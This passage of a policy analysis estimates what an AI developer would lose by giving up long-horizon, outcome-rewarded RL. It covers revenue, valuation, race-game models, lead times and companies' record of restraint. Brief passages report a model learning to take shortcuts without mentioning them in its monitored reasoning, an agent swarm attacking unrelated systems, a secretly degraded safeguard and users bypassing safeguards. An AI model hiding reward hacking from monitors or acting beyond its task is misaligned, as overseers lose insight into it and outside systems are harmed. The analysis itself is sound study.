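The high case is about 50 times the low one. Uncertainty about s contributes a factor of 5, the agent share a factor of 4 and l a factor of 2.4. Knowing how customers respond to a weaker agent would therefore narrow the range more than better product figures from Anthropic would. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. The low case is a fraction of that and would hardly affect the company, but the high case would matter a great deal.

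Both cases assume that a customer either stays at the same price or leaves, but a company with a weaker agent would probably also cut its prices. If Anthropic kept every customer by charging 10% less for all agent work, it would lose $1.5 billion a year with an agent share of 18%, or $6 billion with a share of 74%. The $1.5 billion is more than the loss in the low case.

The estimate also counts only one year's revenue and ignores growth, which makes it too low. Customers who were with Anthropic in September 2025 now spend about nine times as much, so losing a customer then would have meant losing about nine times that customer's 2025 spending a year later. The estimate also leaves out the value of the agents Anthropic uses internally, although Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's competitive position depends on automating its own research.

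### Valuation

At $18.50 of valuation for each dollar of run rate, the low case would remove about $7 billion from Anthropic's value and the high case about $330 billion. These figures assume that investors would keep paying the same multiple. They pay it because they expect revenue to grow, and they would expect slower growth from a company that had given up its best method of improving agents. If the multiple fell from 18.5 to 15, Anthropic would lose about $280 billion of value even if it kept all its customers.

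Reactions to the slowdown give some idea of how sensitive investors are. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4% when the third-quarter revenue became known, or $60 billion on a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Traders already knew about the rough patch, so the full effect was probably larger. Investors had talked of a $2 trillion valuation before the listing, but the fall to $1.5 trillion is poor evidence about model quality, because technology shares dropped sharply in early November on fears of new AI regulation after the US midterm elections, and many investors were already worried about the industry's spending and debt.

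In the May funding round, investors paid about $20.50 per dollar of run rate, after a period of much faster growth. The multiple has since fallen by about a tenth while revenue growth has fallen by two-thirds, which suggests that investors saw the slowdown as temporary. They would probably take a permanent handicap more seriously.

### Compute that Anthropic must pay for in any case

Anthropic has committed to buying so much computing power that any loss of revenue becomes more dangerous. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts in the filing worth $630 billion. About 70%, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's wider total of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, was $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment and $900.9 billion by November 10.

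Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. Spread evenly over a little more than four years, that is about $106 billion a year, well above its current revenue. The payments will probably start lower and rise, but Anthropic has to keep growing to meet them. Rijo calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) that it owes at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies also sell Claude to their own customers and would gain from some of the switching.

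Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges. At that margin, annual revenue of $81 billion would produce an adjusted operating profit of about $12 billion. If Anthropic lost the $18 billion of revenue in the high case and could cut no costs, it would instead have a loss of about $6 billion a year.

For now, Anthropic could cut some of its compute spending. In the second quarter it earned about $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, so $18 billion of lost revenue corresponds to about $8.6 billion of compute. Its short-term commitments cost $5.0 billion in one quarter, or $20 billion a year, and it could let the most expensive of them lapse. Its adjusted profit would then fall to about $3 billion. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity under long contracts, which would lower its costs but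 make them harder to cut if revenue falls.

Under the restriction, Anthropic could also use its spare capacity to run extra attempts at a task. The earlier experiments showed that a weaker agent can sometimes match a stronger one by making several attempts and submitting the best. Extra attempts are expensive for a company that has to rent more processors, but much cheaper for one that has already paid for its processors and lost some of the customers who used them. Anthropic could absorb the cost and charge the customer for a single attempt, at least on tasks where tests can pick out the best attempt.

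## Models of competition when one developer holds back

The estimate of revenue at risk assumes that Anthropic's rivals would not change their behavior. But if a developer gave up long-horizon, outcome-rewarded RL, its rivals might train harder, carry on as before, or give it up too. Formal models of AI races show when each response makes sense, and whether a developer can still compete if it alone pays for safety.

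### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote a model that much of the later work cites. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e stands for enmity: at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Giving up a training method amounts to buying some s at the expense of score. If the permitted recipe is nearly as good as the forbidden one, skill matters much more than that purchase, and µ is large.

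Take n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, and all choose the same s. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the expected gain is ε × se ÷ µ. But the team would have won anyway in 1 case out of n, and there it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals this cost, which happens at

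s = µ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

Doubling either the number of teams or the enmity therefore halves safety, unless safety was complete to begin with. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
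|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities, because they can then see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that sees a close rival.

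The last column also shows how much safety a single developer can afford. Say the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which is worthwhile only if s − Δ is more than the s(1 − e) it gets by letting the leader win. The leader is therefore secure as long as

s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

A developer with a lead of 0.4 can maintain a safety level of 0.4 when enmity is 1 and 0.8 when enmity is 0.5.

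This race ends when one developer wins, whereas AI companies compete for customers every month. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a softer contest in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08. A lab one month behind two equal rivals then wins the commercial prize 32% of the time, compared with 33% if it were level with them, and a lab one year behind wins 17% of the time. Gan chose 1.08 to make three racing labs spend half their computing power on research, so it doesn't measure how customers behave.

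### When rivals might hold back too

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each gains by being careless. The payoffs to developer A might look like this:

| | B holds back | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8 | 2 |
| A does not | 9 | 4 |

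If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is rational for A when

8p + 2(1 − p) > 9p + 4(1 − p),

which is never true. Now suppose customers or regulators penalize a company that exploits a careful rival, so that the 9 falls to 7. A will hold back if p is above two-thirds. If the cost of holding back alone also shrinks, so that the 2 becomes 3, p only has to exceed one-half.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a number here: more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from joint restraint (the 8), a smaller loss from holding back when others don't (the 2), a smaller gain from exploiting others (the 9) and a worse outcome when nobody holds back (the 4). The 2 reflects what a developer loses by giving up long-horizon RL, so research that improves the permitted recipe makes cooperation easier even if companies trust each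 other no more than before. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small gain in speed is then enough to take the lead.

The payoffs also depend on who suffers from a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two firms earn 59 each if both develop safely. A firm that develops unsafely against a safe rival earns 121.6, but loses everything with some probability. Safe development by both firms is stable only if that probability is at least 51.5%, because a 48.5% chance of earning 121.6 is worth no more than a certain 59. Unsafe development by both firms is also stable until the probability reaches 92.1%, because a firm that switches to safe development alone earns just 5.4.

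*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster ruins both sides, whoever causes it. The risk therefore cancels out of each side's decision about whether to move first, so a higher risk does not deter racing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also assumes a shared disaster, but lets two firms speed up and slow down at any time in response to each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability is above that threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The risk that firms face by racing, expressed as a constant rate, is λ.

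| Risk from racing | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or mutual restraint |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Mutual restraint |

In the example of the middle case, the leader slows to the pace of safety while the follower catches up. If the follower then slows as well, both stay safe permanently. If the follower keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. The loss is only 1.5%, but a leader that expects the follower to keep racing will not slow down. Above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

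Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their internal models, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In their model, firms can respond when a rival accelerates, so the prospect of being caught deters acceleration. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so more information only helps them cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving outside evaluators access to internal research. A restriction on training methods would need such evaluators even more, because no one can tell from the finished model alone how long its training episodes were.

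### How long a lead lasts

Consider a developer with a lead of L months. Accepting the restriction costs it a one-off delay of T months, and from then on it progresses at a fraction r of its rivals' speed. Its lead shrinks by 1 − r each month, so

months until rivals catch up = (L − T) ÷ (1 − r).

With L = 3, T = 1 and r = 0.8, the result is 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 months. In the earlier example of a company that gets half the usual research help from AI, r is 1.54 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.8. The public comparisons suggested a T of two to five months on shorter tasks and more than a year on long ones.

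Estimates of L depend on the rival and the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Companies may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so the true gaps could be longer.

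The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) compares the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of 4–7 months for slightly older models. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap, since *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones.

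The leading closed models are closer to one another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index on September 1, 2026, and that the best open model was three points behind the leader. So the four closed models were within three points of each other. The table assumes a one-month lead over a leading closed rival and keeps r at 0.8.

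| Lead before the restriction | T = 1 month | T = 2 months | T = 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (close closed rival, assumed) | Level at once | Behind at once | Behind at once |
| 3 months (open-weight models overall) | 10 months | 5 months | Behind at once |
| 6.5 months (open-weight models, cybersecurity) | 27.5 months | 22.5 months | 7.5 months |

A leading company could stay ahead of open-weight models for some time if the delay were short, but it would probably lose its lead over other closed models almost immediately. Competitors that train on the leader's output would also slow down, so its lead over them would last longer.

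The gap between open and closed models can also shrink without restrictions. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would close their 4.4-month lag in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which suggests the gap isn't closing.

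### What changes when AI speeds up research

A fixed r ignores the fact that a developer gets less research help from its own models as it falls behind. To show the size of this effect, suppose that a developer's research speed doubles with every 12 months of progress, measured at today's pace. If the restricted developer moves at 0.8 of its rivals' speed when they are level, then

r = 0.8 × 2^(D ÷ 12),

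where D is its lead in months of progress, negative if it is behind. With a two-month lead, r is 0.90. At six months behind it is 0.57.

| Progress by rivals (months at today's pace) | Lead with r fixed at 0.8 | Lead when r changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 20 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 30 | −4 | −4.7 |
| 40 | −6 | −9.4 |

The feedback helps the restricted developer keep its lead at first, but widens the gap once it falls behind. Rivals are accelerating too, so they would complete those 40 months of progress in about 16 calendar months. The restricted developer would lose its lead after about nine months.

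If the developer's lead had been above 3.9 months after the initial delay, r would have been above 1, and the developer would have pulled further ahead despite the restriction. A large enough lead can therefore offset the restriction indefinitely, but the overall lead over open-weight models is less than 3.9 months even before any delay.

A lead of a few months may also matter more later in development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that 1.5 years separate an AI that automates software engineering from one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. In Gan's version of those 18 months, the second half of the progress takes only the last three months. When a developer with a three-month lead finished, its rival would be only halfway through that progress, and a three-month delay would eliminate the lead.

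The same reasoning applies to countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader six months ahead can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The formula above would allow only six months, but the paper assumes the follower moves at half speed and so takes 12 months to cover the leader's six-month head start.

### Whether restraint hands the frontier to a less careful rival

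Opponents of one company holding back argue that this changes who leads without making anyone safer. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes this argument, sums it up as "if we don't build it, then they will". *Who Can Say No?* (2026) accepts much of the argument, warning that a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

The argument against holding back is strongest if only the leader's system matters, as in Armstrong's model of an AI race. Suppose a careful developer's AI would cause a disaster 10% of the time and its rival's 30%, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 20%. If the restriction halves the careful developer's risk to 5% but cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to 20%, the overall risk rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%.

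It is uncertain how much less careful the rivals are. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. This is evidence of weak safeguards against misuse, but it is little evidence of whether training made the model pursue its own goals. It is also no evidence about rival closed developers, which are the most likely to take over the lead.

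One reply is that restraint lowers total risk because every developer's systems can cause a disaster. If the two risks above are independent and both systems get built, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. The restriction lowers it to 33.5%, even though the rival's risk is unchanged.

Gan's model adds up risks in this way. With three labs racing, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. The 75% is an input taken from a scenario, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the exact numbers. But when one of three labs makes only a small cut, Gan finds that its rivals slow down only if the commercial prize is more than three times what each lab is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller.

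A second reply is that a developer that trains a competitive agent without long-horizon RL shows others that they can do the same. In the example where only the leader matters, this demonstration would have to lower the rival's risk from 30% to below 24% to make up for the lost lead. That is plausible if agents trained this way score only a few points lower, but a developer that accepted the restriction and visibly fell behind would show its rivals that they need long-horizon RL to compete.

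The third reply is that a company already following a restriction can support a law requiring it without asking rivals to accept a burden it avoids. It can also help regulators write a workable standard. Opponents answer that governments listen to companies at the frontier. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction from a rule that binds all three labs. Staying in the race to keep influence would therefore be better only if it raised the chance of such a rule by more than 27 percentage points.

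The choice between the argument and its replies depends mainly on whether danger comes from every developer near the frontier or only from the leader. If it comes from all of them, one developer's restraint helps unless the others speed up enough to cancel the benefit. If it comes only from the leader, restraint helps only when the developer holding back keeps its lead or its example changes what rivals do. The small gaps between today's leading models favour the first view, since several companies could build a dangerous system within months of one another. Rapid acceleration of research would favour the second, because a lead of a few months could then decide which company's system mattered.

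## What AI companies and governments have done when restraint was costly

In race models, a developer holds back alone only if it would lose little compared with its lead, or if it expects rivals to follow. The public record since 2023 mostly fits these models. Companies have delayed releases, refused some customers and let in outside inspectors at their own expense. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

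### Restraint in training

No frontier developer is known to have capped the length of its RL episodes or given up outcome rewards. Companies disclose little about training, so one could have done so quietly. But a company that accepted that disadvantage would have good reason to advertise it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

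The closest some developers have come to limiting RL is choosing not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating. A model punished for writing about a shortcut may learn to take the shortcut without writing about it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which engineers accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts in its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

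Developers who follow this rule lose little beyond an easy way to make a model look better behaved. Outcome rewards still shape the reasoning, because training like the Nebius run makes every token of a successful attempt more likely. The rule allows long-horizon, outcome-rewarded RL, so a company can follow the rule without falling behind.

Keeping training pressure off an agent's reasoning complicates one of the permitted substitutes for long-horizon, outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning. A judge who scores each step, as in MONA, makes fewer mistakes if the agent explains its actions, but rewarding convincing explanations also puts pressure on what the agent writes. A developer who wanted both restraints would have to keep the explanation separate from the reasoning and show the judge only the explanation.

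### Restraint in releases and customers

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to sell it to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic feared attackers would use it before defenders had time to repair their systems. Anthropic instead gave access to invited organisations through Project Glasswing. By June the programme covered about 200 vetted organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's plan to go public.

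The decision delayed Anthropic's general sales by about two months. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most capable class available to the general public, with filters that sent risky biology and cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter, though it might have grown faster with an earlier release. Anthropic could also use Mythos Preview in its own research throughout, whereas a developer that gives up a training method loses the resulting skill even for internal use.

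Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a federal court that billions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. In August a district court ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

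Even if the whole $200 million was due within a year, it was only 1.4% of Anthropic's $14 billion run rate at the time. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the refusal also earned the company trust, citing the rise in its valuation from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May. That rise is weak evidence of trust, because revenue growth accounts for all of it. Investors paid about $27 per dollar of run-rate revenue in February and $20.50 in May. Trust may still have brought in some of the revenue.

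The commentary is more convincing when it argues that the market cannot reward invisible restraint. SaferAI cut its rating of Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, without any visible effect on the company's fundraising. A refusal to build autonomous weapons makes the news, but if a company shortened its training episodes, customers would notice only that its agent was weaker.

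Disclosure can give a company's hidden choices consequences. The 319-page document that Anthropic published with Fable 5 mentioned a safeguard that would secretly worsen the model's answers to anyone it classified as using the model to develop a rival frontier model. Researchers found the passage within hours, and about a day later Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. A company that gave up long-horizon RL would similarly have to document its training before customers or regulators could give it any credit.

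### The withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a retreat. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safety standards as models became more capable. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities advanced faster than the necessary safeguards. That version also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

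Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed the pause commitment. Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of goals it calls ambitious but non-binding, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases. It also reclassified some safeguards as industry-wide recommendations, writing in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

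Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Anthropic's policy, a company that paused alone would let the developers with the weakest protections take the lead. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and thought an honest constraint was better than a commitment nobody would keep. It also warned that companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might retreat from their commitments too.

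Traders on a prediction market lowered the probability that Anthropic would ever pause from about a third to about 2% by June 2026, with a drop at each revision of the policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* blames investors for the revisions, because Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it weakened the policy. But this is weak evidence. The valuation rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026, so revisions at almost any time would have fit the pattern. Kaplan's explanation, that competitors were too close, also fits the dates.

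Other companies wrote the exception into their policies. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework update, OpenAI stated that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind describes some of its measures as recommendations for the industry, because they protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

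In the payoff table from the previous section, a company that holds back alone gets 2 and a company in an open race gets 4. A rival clause lets a company that is holding back alone join the race. Some companies might never commit to anything without that right, so the clause can make promises more common, but it also lets every company lower its standards to match the least careful developer's.

A clause of this kind would let a company drop a promise to avoid long-horizon RL on the day it was made, because all the leading rivals already use the method. A company could write a stricter clause that released it from the promise only when it had fallen a stated distance behind, such as three months on agreed tests, but nobody has published one.

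### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's corporate structure would, on paper, let it give up some profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Outside shareholders who wanted faster training therefore could not force it by vote, though they could sell their shares.

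Anthropic warned in the filing's risk factors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's concern that this could lead to safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. A company that planned to slow down whenever safety fell behind would have had less reason to include that warning.

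Mowshowitz reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down alone. On this reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but it thinks its other proposals for slowing AI are useless unless the whole industry adopts them. Its core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

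Press quotations from the filing confirm one part of this account, that Anthropic depends on automated research. Anthropic wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It also warned that people might lose the ability to understand and control some of the company's processes. The claim that Anthropic expects to lose without automated research is Mowshowitz's summary, not a quotation from the filing.

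On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its scaling policy for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is met when one year brings as much progress as would be expected in two years without major help from AI. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from unpublished figures in Anthropic's August risk report, although the public version described it only as less than twofold. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

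Anthropic could keep training after meeting the threshold, but the policy calls for it to record its critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and systematically assess its models' alignment. These measures add cost and supervision.

### The delay that followed

Twenty days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Anthropic acted alone, so Mowshowitz's October reading looks slightly too strict.

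Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". If the whole delay carried through to the company's agents, and time horizons doubled every 3.5 months, a rival that kept going would gain about 30% in the length of tasks its agents could handle:

2^(1.4 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 1.3,

where 1.4 is six weeks in months. The real loss is probably smaller. Anthropic postponed pretraining, and nothing in that decision stops it from applying more RL to the models it already has. A delay of this kind may even make post-training more important to the company for a while.

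CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead to use for alignment research. If that is right, a six-week delay would lose Anthropic first place unless its rivals also slowed down.

The table sets the delay beside the other things companies have given up alone, and beside the earlier estimate for long-horizon RL.

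| Restraint | Known or estimated cost | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| Not penalising written reasoning | No published loss of capability | Outcome-rewarded RL |
| Refusing some military uses | A $200 million contract, with billions more at risk | The model and its other customers |
| Keeping Mythos Preview off general sale | About two months of general sales | The model, for its own use and invited customers |
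| Postponing the next model's pretraining | At least six weeks | Its full training recipe |
| Giving up long-horizon, outcome-rewarded RL (estimate) | Two to five months on shorter tasks, more than a year on long ones | Pretraining, SFT and short-episode RL |

Even the low end of the last estimate is about one and a half times as long as the six-week delay, and the figure for long tasks is at least eight times as long. The delay also happens once, while a restriction on training would apply to every later model. So the record contains no example of a company accepting, on its own, a loss as large as this one might be. If better substitutes cut the loss to a few weeks, it would fall within the range Anthropic has already accepted.

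The record is also better evidence about Anthropic than about AI developers in general. Anthropic made three of the four sacrifices in the table, and it publicizes its safety decisions more than most companies do, partly because it hopes others will copy them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he doesn't quantify either. Other companies also make sacrifices, as OpenAI did when it paused internal access to a long-running model, and some of these may never become public.

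### Proposals to slow down together

Companies have been more willing to support limits that would also bind their rivals. In June 2026, Anthropic published an essay on AI systems that build their successors, arguing that the world should have the option of pausing. It supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI argued in a report that the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

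Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives a team of outside evaluators access like that of its own employees.
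- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The evaluators check training processes as well as finished models, so they could verify a limit on RL horizons if a company adopted one. The other two steps need other companies or governments. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the race models, joint limits are easier to accept than a limit on one company for the same reason.

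OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX develops the Grok models, both responded favourably to the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out that the plan came from the head of the company that was winning the race. Rules that slow everyone equally preserve the leading company's advantage, so it has an interest in them. This interest does not make the rules bad, but it is a reason for someone else to write them.

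At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amodei welcomed it because it advocated steps on evaluators similar to his own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

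On November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported this in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity.

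Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, offering to collaborate but warning that such limits would push developers towards more RL. The companies' most specific joint proposal could therefore increase their use of the method that safety researchers want them to give up.

Amodei's November essay outlines legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a general slowing of the frontier. These principles cover the pace and oversight of AI development, not training methods, but a speed limit could still affect which method developers choose. If the law capped the rate of improvement below what long-horizon RL makes possible, a developer would lose less by using substitutes for it, because rivals that kept using it could not use their full advantage.

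### Antitrust law

Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree on limits. US law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, but it lets a company decide by itself to make a weaker product. A company therefore loses the most by taking the lawful course. Felstead (2026) pointed out in June that antitrust law might prevent the pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

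In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

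Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Guidance might be enough for companies to exchange test results or share methods for training agents without long-horizon RL. A binding promise not to use a more profitable training method looks much more like the agreements that antitrust law exists to prevent. A statute that imposed the limit on every company would avoid this problem, because the companies would be following a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

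### Governments and the rivalry with China

American officials and companies most often cite fear of losing to China as their reason for not slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that both groups expect to lose the lead if they slow down unilaterally. They also face financial pressure to continue, since roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, still calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely without arguing for it. Anthropic's promise to stop has no effect as long as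 the company holds that view.

US policy has shifted partly toward safety during 2026. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first to beat China. But the White House also withdrew a tougher draft of an executive order for fear of slowing the race, and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

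On June 12, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most powerful models, after a report that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours. It has since released newer ones. The order shows that officials will accept a commercial cost to a leading US company when they see a security threat. But it covered only finished models, so Anthropic could keep training new ones.

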